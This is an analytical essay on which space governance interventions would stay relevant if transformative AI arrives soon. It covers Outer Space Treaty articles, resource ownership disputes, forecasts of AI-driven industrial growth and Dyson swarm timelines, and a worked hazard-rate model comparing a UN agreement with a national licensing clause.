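# Which Space Governance Interventions Stay Relevant Under Short AI Timelines

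## What is being decided and five ways to influence it

Space governance consists of the laws, norms and institutions that shape what states and companies do beyond Earth. Most people in the field work on near-term matters such as satellites, debris and weapons. Far fewer work on resource allocation, meaning who ends up controlling orbits, sunlight, and the material of the Moon, asteroids, planets and other stars, and on what terms. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that 400 to 500 people work in the field and that fewer than five research it with the very long run in mind.

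In a field that small, a newcomer with a few years and limited money could plausibly make a difference, but choosing where to spend them is hard. A UN negotiation, a national licensing law and a training programme take different amounts of time, and transformative AI may come before any of them has an effect.

Transformative AI is AI that can replace most human research and industrial labour, greatly speeding up technological and economic change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI does the work of researchers, decades of technological progress could fit into years or months, and that very fast industrial growth would probably follow, eventually extending beyond Earth. People with short timelines think transformative AI will probably arrive within about ten years. Some who take the subject seriously are less confident. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines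 go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued for considering a broad range of dates and thought a decade likely.

The deadline that matters to a newcomer is the point after which control of large space resources becomes very hard to change. It may come before or after most of the expansion into space. If two governments signed a durable division of the solar system before anyone had built much there, the deadline would come early. If off-world industry kept depending on Earth for parts and fuel, governments on Earth could still change who controls it, and the deadline might come long after building started.

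### The resources

Orbits are the part of space that people already use heavily. More than 10,000 satellites were operating in low Earth orbit by mid-2025, according to 80,000 Hours, and they provide communications, navigation and early warning of missile launches. Useful orbits can fill up, and Sandler (2025) warns in *Governing Outer Space* that without clear rules debris could make low Earth orbit unusable.

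Sunlight is a far bigger prize. The Sun radiates in all directions, so at Earth's distance *d* its light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*², so it intercepts (*R*/2*d*)² of the total. With *R* = 6,371 km and *d* = 149.6 million km, that is about one part in 2.2 billion. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives "around two-billionths", which looks like a slip for one two-billionth.) Writers on the subject usually round the gain from capturing all of the Sun's output to a billionfold. Even collectors that caught one millionth of it would receive about 2,200 times the sunlight that falls on the whole Earth.

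Lunar and asteroid material matters partly because those collectors have to be built from something. The Moon has water, helium-3 and regolith, the loose dust and rock on its surface. Asteroids have metals. *Moon mining is getting closer to reality* (Vitoloni, 2025) lists rocket propellant and energy for long missions among the possible uses, and *The Space Gold Rush* (Guerra) describes private companies betting on an off-planet economy built from such materials.

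Dollar estimates of asteroids' value deserve some suspicion. *Space Mining in Practice*, an article from the European Society of International Law, cites a figure from the asteroid database Asterank of $1.5 trillion in profit from the ten most cost-effective asteroids. But EJIL Blog's *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?* points out that mining a few large asteroids could change world prices for some raw materials. An estimate based on today's prices would then no longer hold. If industry grows quickly, the number of machines and collectors the material could become is probably a better measure.

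*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach at most about 10 billion galaxies, with around 100 billion stars in each. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. The probes would carry only information and enough machinery to start building on arrival. They could reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade, and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. Energy is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but nobody has built the necessary machinery, including a way to slow the probes down at their destination.

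Allocation is urgent because of the worry that whoever reaches space first will keep what they take, not because of scale alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to Russia, which used a temporary edge in military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still draws power from that land. In space, the leader might not have to fight. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this argument in *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that a country or company with a billion times more energy than the rest could outgrow them.

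This argument has at least two weaknesses. An actor growing fast enough to industrialise the solar system might already dominate on Earth, in which case space resources would add little to its lead. And the claim that early settlers could hold a star system permanently assumes that interstellar war favours defenders, because attackers have to cross vast distances and a cloud of dust could destroy anything arriving near the speed of light. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes in a footnote that there is no standard treatment of that question. 80,000 Hours thinks it is much less clear how to make an important difference in space governance than in the areas it ranks highest.

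### The Outer Space Treaty

The basic law is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, whose formal title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. It had 118 parties in late 2025, including all the major spacefaring nations, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*. Three of its seventeen articles matter most for space resources. Experts at UN meetings on the subject named all three among the most relevant provisions, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024).

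Article I has two halves that can conflict. The first says that states must explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of economic or scientific development, and that space is "the province of all mankind". The second says that all states are free to explore and use space without discrimination and have free access to every area of celestial bodies. A country with no space programme can cite the first half to ask for a share of the proceeds, and a country with a mining industry can cite the second to refuse. The text contains no formula for sharing benefits, and lawyers are still working out what the benefit clause requires. *For the Benefit of All Peoples* (Töpfer, 2026) is a master's thesis on how to interpret that paragraph.

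Article II, the non-appropriation rule, bars "national appropriation" anywhere in space, including the Moon and planets, whether a state claims sovereignty, uses or occupies a place, or tries "any other means". So a state cannot acquire part of the Moon by planting a flag or by building a base and staying there. In September 2026 President Donald Trump posted "The Moon is ours", which Open Magazine's *From ‘The Moon is ours’ to ‘Hormuz is American territory’* (2026) counted among his wildest claims of the year. A social media post has no legal effect on ownership, but a formal claim in those terms would directly contradict Article II.

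The word "national" leaves a gap, since a company might say that it is claiming a crater on its own behalf. Article VI largely closes this gap by making each state internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether by government agencies or private firms, and requiring it to ensure that they comply with the treaty. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state, so in practice no company can lawfully operate in space unless a government is responsible for it.

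The treaty doesn't define the "appropriate" state, though, or set a minimum standard of supervision. A firm with offices in several countries may be able to choose the one with the loosest supervision.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, owners keep ownership of objects they launch into space or build on a celestial body. A company that covered the sunniest ridge on the Moon with solar panels would own only the panels, but nobody else could put panels there. Article IX requires states to act with due regard to each other's interests and to consult before any activity that might cause harmful interference. This gives the excluded party a right to complain, but the treaty sets up no court to hear the complaint. Any party may also withdraw on one year's notice. Critics such as Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, regard the treaty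 as aspirational and weak.

### Who owns what a company digs up

Suppose a company extracts a tonne of ice from a lunar crater. Under Articles II and VI it would be very hard to argue that the company now owns the crater. Whether it owns the ice is the main unsettled question in the law of space resources.

The argument for ownership begins with the freedom of use in Article I. Using ice as propellant means burning it, and it would be strange to have the freedom to use something that nobody may ever own. On this reading, Article II covers places, and ice in a tank is no longer part of one. The usual comparison is with fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though no state owns the water.

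Opponents cite the end of Article II, which rules out appropriation by use and "by any other means". They add that a government granting its companies title to lunar ice gives away something it never had, and that the gains go to one country's firms although Article I promises the benefit to all. The United States in 2015 and Luxembourg in 2017 passed laws granting such title anyway. ESIL attributes this partly to investors' demand for legal certainty, and describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial among states and experts.

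Neither reading limits how much a company may take. The fishing comparison works tolerably well for a tonne of ice, but much less well for a small asteroid that a company takes apart completely, because the company ends up owning all of the material without ever having claimed the celestial body itself. Both camps can put this problem off while mining is small-scale, but they could not do so in an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once robots can build more robots and factories.

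A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) has been drafting non-binding principles on space resources. One possible addition to its October 2025 draft was a statement that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. Space Renaissance International, a non-governmental observer, quotes the sentence in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). Several phrases are in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and the document lists the sentence among the proposals on which the group had no common understanding. The chair circulated a consolidated draft in September 2026, which states can still revise (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*). Even if the final principles include the sentence, the word "inherently" leaves room to argue that some extraction,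 at some scale, is appropriation.

Others would rather postpone the mining. Pultarova (2026), in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, reports that researchers called in November 2026 for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon because they feared irreversible damage to its environment. MacAskill also favours delay, but because he wants to keep options open until people know better how to use space resources.

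The legal debate does not match the long-run stakes very well. Lawyers argue mostly about lunar ice and asteroid metal, but the largest resource in the solar system is sunlight, which a fleet of collectors could gather without extracting anything from a celestial body. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill notices a similar mismatch in the treaty's recurring phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies", which treats nearly all the material in the solar system as an afterthought. He also thinks it is unclear which private uses of space resources, if any, would breach the treaty.

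### Five kinds of intervention

One way to influence the outcome is to work on consensus agreements, which in practice means working through COPUOS. Proposals move from its subcommittees to the full committee and then to the UN General Assembly. Open Lunar Foundation's *Inside COPUOS* defends this process as slow but productive. Every member has to accept the text, so a finished agreement has very wide backing, although it may not be binding.

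National laws and licences are the second option. Article VI obliges governments to authorise what their companies do in space, so a government can attach conditions to its permission. In the United States, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries while the Federal Communications Commission regulates satellite operations, as a commenter on the *Space governance problem profile* notes.

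Advocates can also work with existing norms without changing the texts. These norms include the duty of due regard and the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for lunar missions that had 70 signatories in August 2026, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). Advocates can try to get states and companies to follow such norms and interpret them in ways that would still make sense for a much larger space industry. Brookings' *Due regard and the evolving law of outer space operations* predicts that such practice will define the early rules and that formal law will build on it later.

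Another option is to fund courses, fellowships and research posts for people who may later work for a space agency, a national delegation or a launch company. 80,000 Hours recommends policy jobs, think tanks and private industry for people who want to have an influence. The hope is that when a decision comes up at short notice, someone involved in making it will already have thought about large-scale resource use.

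The fifth kind of work links space to AI governance venues, meaning any body or process where people make rules for advanced AI, from government agencies and summits to a company's own policies. An advocate might try to get a commitment on space resources into an agreement about AI, or ask an AI developer to adopt one. Governments could have their own reasons to connect the two subjects. An episode of Forethought's podcast, ForeCast, discussed how the advantages of moving first in space could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race takes place.

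## How soon after advanced AI space resources could be claimed

Before anyone could gain lasting control of the solar system's resources, AI would probably have to automate research, robots would have to take over physical production, and some of that production would have to move into space. The evidence is weaker for each successive step. Researchers measure AI's progress every few months, but estimates for industry come from economic tables, and those for space come mostly from one 2013 model and the judgement of a few people who have worked with it.

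### Automating research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why this step would speed up everything after it. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. Once AI contributed as much to research as people do, total research effort would therefore start growing far faster than it ever has. Mathematics and software would advance fastest, while fields that need slow or expensive experiments, probably including space hardware, would lag behind.

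METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have since reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings away, so if the trend continues, by late 2028 models would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled human a year.

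The slope of the trend seems fairly solid. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that would shift the trend only about four months earlier or later. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

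Individual data points can still mislead. In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she decided this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

It is much less clear how far the trend applies to work whose results are hard to check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models directly on tasks in those fields because a computer can check the answers, but it can't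 check a choice of research direction.

Data from inside the companies add to this doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

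If AI were improving at real work at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or 18 months. That would matter little to someone planning a ten-year UN negotiation. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

The best evidence for short timelines comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI progress there was running at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found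 most informative. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations.

Some of the shortest published timelines now rely heavily on that assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They roughly mean that a company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration as large as METR's figures implied had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. They were right to update on such a surprise, but it is also a reason to limit trust in the revised model. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, though they want companies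 to slow it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. Such a system would not yet be transformative AI, since it would still have to replace most industrial labour. Longer forecasts tend to be vaguer. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) says that no one knows whether AI able to do human work at a competitive cost will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Toby Ord's case for a broad range of dates is more consistent with Binder's uncertainty than with a forecast of 2027.

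### Automating physical industry

Building more factories is of limited use today because there aren't enough workers to staff them. If AI could operate robots well enough to replace factory and construction workers, factories could produce their own workforce. This is the core of the argument for an industrial explosion.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, divides the transformation into phases. AI first directs human workers, so the number of workers still limits output. Machines then copy themselves without human labour. Eventually manufacturing becomes precise down to the atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss both the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources might set.

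Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates slower growth from much more ordinary assumptions. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one holds. He replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, and calculates how fast the whole system could expand.

With a single industry, the idea fits on one line. Suppose that making one unit of output uses up *a* units of materials and requires *k* units of machinery, which wears out at a rate of δ a year. If everything left over goes into new machinery, the economy grows at

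*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − δ.

With the invented values *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, output grows at a rate of 0.73 a year and doubles in about 11 months. Binder solves the same kind of problem for all 402 industries together, using a method from John von Neumann, and finds that output could double roughly every year.

The result holds under several changes in assumptions. The economy still doubles in well under two years when construction delays are included. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months, and if they replaced fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference, because they are a small fraction of total output. Binder assumes 2017 production methods, which is probably too pessimistic for a world with millions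 of AI researchers. He also leaves out the rising cost of extracting raw materials as the best deposits run out, but mining is only about 1% of output.

Yearly doubling would begin some time after the AI arrived, because the robots and automated factories would have to be built first. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

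That robot figure is hard to reconcile with current supply chains. Epoch AI found that robot production doubles about every three years on average, and that output cannot grow much faster than current trends until new factories open. A shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times current output but only a twentieth of ten million a year. Binder's first few years still look optimistic, even though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond and his robots include excavators and simple arms as well as humanoids.

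Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. This seems right for factory work, provided people can retrain and move, but less convincing for bottlenecks such as permits and local opposition, which extra workers do little to relieve. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the process, but in an interview with Forethought he argued that competition makes restraint unstable, because any country that held back would fall behind one that did not.

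The country that leads in AI may not lead in industry. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might lose the race to human-level AI but then expand their industry faster. An agreement on space governance among the leading AI developers could therefore leave out the country that ends up with the most factories.

### Moving industry into space

If the economy and its energy use doubled every year, humanity would need more power than all the sunlight reaching Earth provides in about 13 years. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and that sunlight carries roughly 8,700 times as much. Waste heat would probably cause problems well before then. Companies may expand into space earlier for commercial reasons, and some already plan orbital data centres.

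Jordan Stone, who works on long-term space governance, thinks construction of a Dyson swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Stone expects a complete one to take between 20 and 60 years to build. In reply to a commenter, Stone conceded that this construction time was a subjective opinion, was not well justified, and was based mostly on an unpublished reworking of a model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg.

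In Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 model, machines mine Mercury for material to build solar collectors, which power more mining. Gathering the material takes about 31 years, and 99% of it comes out in the last four. Building a collector takes five years, so the whole project takes about 36.

In the model, going from 1% to 100% in four years is a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, so the amount mined doubles about every seven months. Stone describes the five-year build time as essentially the doubling time, but this can't be right for the model as a whole, because 31 years would then allow only six doublings.

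The model's timeline is too short because it doesn't account for refining materials and building infrastructure. Stone thinks the timeline is too long in another respect, because advanced robots might build a collector in days or weeks rather than five years. Stone also doubts that anyone would take Mercury apart.

The commenter who questioned Stone's range thought that even 20 years might be too long. Suppose an industry in space starts with 10⁹ kg of equipment and grows until it has processed 10²³ kg, roughly the mass of Mercury. It has to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴, and log₂(10¹⁴) is about 46.5, so it has to double 46.5 times. At one doubling a month this takes just under four years. (Mercury is really about 3.3 × 10²³ kg, which adds less than two doublings.)

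The same sum with other doubling times gives very different answers:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to grow from 10⁹ to 10²³ kg | Leader's advantage from a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Fastest case discussed by Forethought | 11 months | Finishes before the rival starts |
| 1 month | The commenter's example | 3.9 years | 4,096 times |
| 7 months | Implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's last four years | 27 years | 3.3 times |
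| 1 year | Binder, for industry on Earth | 46.5 years | 2 times |
| 3 years | Epoch AI, for robot production today | 140 years | 1.26 times |

A billion kilograms is more than 2,000 times the mass of the International Space Station, and getting it off Earth would be an enormous job for a launch industry that American companies dominate. But starting with only 100 tonnes would add just 13 doublings, which would take about another year at a doubling a month, or another 13 years at a doubling a year.

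Heat would probably prevent monthly doubling from continuing until all of Mercury was used. Machines in space can shed heat only by radiating it or ejecting hot material. Lifting the last half of Mercury's mass against the planet's gravity in a month would take around 2 × 10²³ watts. If a tenth of that became heat at the surface, the remaining planet would have to be hotter than the Sun's surface to radiate it away. The commenter had set heat aside, and suggested that using many cold asteroids might avoid the problem. The main asteroid belt has only 2 or 3% of 10²³ kg, but at this growth rate, that would end growth only about five doublings sooner.

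Stone expects the more likely constraint to be a shortage of some rare material, perhaps one needed for onboard computers. Such a shortage is hard to rule out because the doubling calculation treats all mass as equally useful. If an essential ingredient made up a millionth of the material the machines mined, but they needed ten times that proportion to build copies of themselves, growth would depend on finding richer deposits or a substitute, however quickly they could process ordinary rock.

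Another commenter objected that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist. The commenter said that the people working on it are in separate, poorly funded groups, and that their work is as far from a self-copying factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith is from a modern battery plant. Sending power across the solar system and surviving the radiation there are also hard problems. Closing the gap quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme.

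Stone's argument assumes that advanced AI would do much of this research, so the objection is strongest against a project starting with today's knowledge. AI researchers would still need to test mining and refining equipment in low gravity and vacuum, and greater intelligence would not shorten a test that takes two years to reach an asteroid. They could run many tests at once, or use the Moon, but it would be difficult to confirm in a few months that a factory can repair itself for decades. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long this stage would last, but it could easily add more delay than the three years between forecasts of advanced AI in 2027 and in 2030.

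### When control becomes hard to reverse

Stone divides the competition for humanity's long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone may gain control of Earth, through the most powerful AI or through self-copying machines. If nobody does, someone may gain control of the solar system through a Dyson swarm. If nobody wins that contest either, competition moves to the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that about 70% of the long-term outcome depends on the first stage, 30% on the second, and almost none on the third. An actor with even a partial swarm could use its energy to launch interstellar probes or to stop others from launching theirs, so the contest for the solar system would probably determine who reached other stars.

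Davidson guesses that growth on Earth alone would settle the contest, so the second stage may not add much. The argument depends on growth being faster than exponential. If two economies each double every year, the ratio between them stays the same, but if the larger one grows at a faster rate, for instance because it can fund more research, the ratio keeps rising. According to Davidson, an actor that started with more than half of the world's resources and didn't trade would then control an ever larger share of output.

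Human energy use could double 13 times before it matches the sunlight reaching Earth, so this process has a lot of room. Stone replied that Earth's growth would eventually slow, and that a weaker country might put an unusually large share of its resources into space and overtake the leader there. Both Davidson and Stone were tentative. If Davidson is right, people who care about who gets space resources should mostly work on who controls advanced AI.

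In Stone's example of how quickly a lead could grow, an actor spends $500 million on solar collectors in space. After four years its collecting area has grown about 80-fold, so a rival starting then would need $40 billion to match it. This makes the lead look larger than it is, because the rival's economy would have been growing too. If industry on Earth had doubled every year, it would be 16 times larger, and raising $40 billion would be no harder than raising $2.5 billion at the start. The first commenter made the related point that countries able to build self-copying industry would all be racing already, and none would choose to wait a year.

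A fivefold disadvantage could still be decisive, and even in Binder's slower economy, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's production. Whether that advantage becomes permanent depends partly on whether the leader offers others a share or uses its extra capacity to keep them out.

These figures give a very wide range of dates. If AI can do all white-collar work in 2028 and electricity generation then takes six years to quadruple, as in Binder's model, serious construction in space might begin in the mid-2030s, close to the start of Stone's range. If industry in space then doubled every month, construction would finish before 2040. If human-level AI arrives in 2050 and industry in space doubles every year, the same steps would finish after 2100. Neither estimate includes time to develop the space technology.

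The deadline for influencing how space resources are divided could come well before most of this expansion, because early leads compound and most of the growth happens at the end. A swarm one-thousandth complete is ten doublings short of the whole, but it would already receive about 2.2 million times the sunlight that falls on Earth. If a leader had four times its rival's capacity at that point, and both kept doubling at the same rate until they ran out of room, the leader would end up with four-fifths of the total. Anyone who wanted a different division might have to secure it while 99.9% of the swarm was still unbuilt. If one actor already dominated Earth, the deadline would have passed before construction started.

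With slower growth, the deadline could fall decades after construction began. At a three-year doubling time, a one-year head start would put the leader only 26% ahead, and a determined rival could close that gap with extra investment. Industry in space might also still depend on parts from Earth. Even after collectors were built, a rival could shade them by building closer to the Sun. Stone takes this as a reason to doubt that several owners could share the Sun's energy for long. It also means that the first to build might not end up in control. Under these conditions, an agreement reached in 2070 could still change who gets most of the sunlight.

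## How to estimate whether an intervention will still matter

The deadline for influencing who controls space resources could come in the 2030s or after 2070. That range is too wide to plan around a single date, but one can still compare interventions by working out how each would fare with an early deadline and with a late one.

An intervention affects who gets the resources only if its supporters finish it before the deadline, it survives the upheaval that transformative AI would bring, and it then changes what powerful actors do. Multiplying these chances gives a rough measure of relevance:

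relevance = (chance it finishes before the deadline) × (chance it then survives the transition) × (chance it then changes what powerful actors do)

A relevance of 0.1 means a one-in-ten chance that the work makes any difference to the outcome. The measure doesn't account for cost or for whether the difference would be good. A harmful rule can therefore score as highly as a wise one, and early rules may well turn out to be bad.

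### The three chances

An intervention is finished when its rules start to apply to the actors who could build in space on a large scale. Agreement among diplomats on a text isn't enough. For example, the 1979 Moon Agreement set fairly demanding rules on natural resources in space, but as 80,000 Hours points out, the biggest space powers never joined.

The chance that an intervention succeeds before the deadline depends on whether it would ever succeed, how long it takes, and the yearly hazard, which is the chance that the deadline arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. If the hazard *h* is constant, the chance that the deadline is still ahead after *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. A probability *p* that the deadline arrives within ten years therefore implies *h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/10). For example, a 50% chance within ten years implies a hazard of about 6.7% a year.

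A rule completed in time can still wash out, meaning that later events or decisions override its effect. A legislature might repeal it, a new institution might replace it, or a government might keep it in law but ignore it. 80,000 Hours treats washout as one of the main arguments against working on space governance at all, and thinks transformative AI makes it especially likely because the political order could change.

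Some past rules have lasted much better than others. In an early forum discussion of long-term space governance, one commenter recalled that the United States made treaties with Native peoples and often lived with them fairly peacefully, until settlers or the government wanted the resources badly enough to find excuses to break the treaties or to use force. The commenter thought the laws of war had held up better, since most states at least claim to follow them and sometimes punish violators. 80,000 Hours gives the more hopeful example of the US Constitution, which has lasted while the country's population grew more than 100-fold. The broken treaties look like the closest match for an industrial explosion, because one side became much stronger just as the resources became more valuable.

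In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone argues that work to prevent power grabs is fairly resistant to washout because nobody has to design policies that last billions of years. A rule that stopped one actor from taking everything would only have to hold until that danger had passed. This is a good answer to the worry that rules decay with time, but it doesn't help much if the actor attempting the grab is strong enough to break the rule.

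The remaining question is whether a surviving rule would change anyone's behaviour. It might do so through fines or lost licences, or because officials and engineers refuse to take part in something illegal. Other countries' reactions could matter even more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if exclusive grabs of space resources clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. So a rule that no court enforces could still have influence, as long as someone has the power to act on a violation. If the leading actor would have shared the resources anyway, the rule has no influence.

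### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an advocate can work on a UN agreement that takes nine years or on a clause in one country's licensing law that takes two. Assume for now that either is certain to be adopted if there is enough time. The agreement has a 50% chance of surviving the transition and, if it survives, a 40% chance of changing what powerful actors do, so its chance of doing both is 20%. The clause is easier to repeal, so its chance of surviving is only 30%, but it has penalties attached, so its chance of changing what they do if it survives is 50%. Its chance of doing both is 15%.

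At a yearly hazard of 10%, the scores are:

- UN agreement: 0.90⁹ × 0.20 = 0.387 × 0.20 = 0.077
- National clause: 0.90² × 0.15 = 0.81 × 0.15 = 0.122

At 2%, the order is reversed:

- UN agreement: 0.98⁹ × 0.20 = 0.834 × 0.20 = 0.167
- National clause: 0.98² × 0.15 = 0.960 × 0.15 = 0.144

The two are equal when 0.20(1 − *h*)⁹ = 0.15(1 − *h*)². Dividing both sides by 0.20(1 − *h*)² gives (1 − *h*)⁷ = 0.75, so *h* is about 4%.

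| Yearly hazard | Chance of the deadline within ten years | UN agreement | National clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0.167 | 0.144 |
| 4% | 34% | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| 10% | 65% | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.027 | 0.096 |

So the advocate should prefer the clause if the chance of the deadline arriving within ten years is more than about one in three.

A constant hazard is unrealistic because the deadline is much less likely to arrive next year than in the mid-2030s, but the comparison doesn't depend on that assumption. Both projects need the first two years, so their risks differ only in the seven years between the completion of the clause and the completion of the agreement. The clause scores higher if, once year two has ended without the deadline arriving, there is more than a 25% chance that it arrives by the end of year nine, however the risk is spread over those years.

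The assumption that the negotiation is certain to succeed matters more. Suppose it has only a 60% chance of producing an agreement, even with unlimited time. The agreement's score then falls to 0.100 at a 2% hazard and 0.046 at 10%. The clause now scores higher on every timeline, because the agreement's score is only 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 even if the deadline never comes. With these numbers, AI timelines affect the choice only if the agreement has at least a 75% chance of success. People who disagree about which intervention is better may therefore be disagreeing about the negotiation's chance of success, not about AI timelines. Legislatures reject proposals too, so a fair comparison would also discount the clause.

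Someone who follows Toby Ord's advice to consider a broad range of dates should calculate the score for each hazard and then average the scores. With equal weight on 2% and 10%, the agreement scores 0.122 and the clause 0.133. That gap is far too small to rely on, given how rough real estimates would be.

### Why the chances are not independent

Multiplying the chances of each step is correct only if each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. It is easy to make the mistake of estimating each chance separately, even though the same facts affect all of them.

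For example, suppose a fast transition and a slow one are equally likely. In the fast one, a negotiation has a 10% chance of finishing, and survival times influence is 0.05. In the slow one, the figures are 90% and 0.35. The correct method is to multiply within each case, which gives relevances of 0.005 and 0.315, and then average them to get 0.16. Averaging each figure first and then multiplying gives only 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. This shortcut underestimates slow work because the negotiation is more likely to finish in the slow transition, where its result is also more likely to matter.

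Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives reasons to expect this pattern in reality. It argues that if AI takes longer to automate its own research, progress afterwards will probably be slower too. One reason is that if each improvement in AI is harder to make, both reaching that point and advancing beyond it take longer. Institutions would then have more warning, and more time to use AI that people can still control.

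Where the leading AI developers are located also depends on when AI research is fully automated. The note includes one author's guess that China has a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country if this happens by the end of 2027, 30% if it happens by 2035 and 50% if it happens by 2045. A clause in American law would do little to directly constrain a Chinese winner, so it has the least influence on long timelines, which also give a UN agreement time to finish. In the invented example, this is a reason to think that 0.15 is too high for the clause when the hazard is low.

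Negotiators can often finish sooner by dropping the provisions that powerful states object to, but those may be the only provisions that would have changed what those states do. An advocate who shortens a negotiation from nine years to five this way might raise the chance of finishing but lower the rule's relevance.

### What unfinished work is worth

The formula assigns no value to work that misses the deadline, which is too harsh. Governments that suddenly need rules for space might take up a draft that experts have already debated rather than write an emergency measure in days. Unfinished research might also help AI complete the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that well-defined questions and good data could make AI useful on a problem sooner, and that gaining even a few months could be valuable when everything else is moving quickly. Talks that improved relations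 between spacefaring powers might reduce the risk of war even if they produced no agreed text.

In the invented example, a 10% hazard gives a 61% chance that the deadline arrives before the agreement is finished. If an unfinished clause is worth nothing, then for the agreement to match the clause, an unfinished agreement would have to be worth about 0.07, or 36% of the value of a finished one. That seems high for a draft that binds nobody. A fraction that high is more plausible for work whose value builds up gradually, such as research, than for a treaty that has no legal force until enough states have joined.

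### The case for leaving space to later AI

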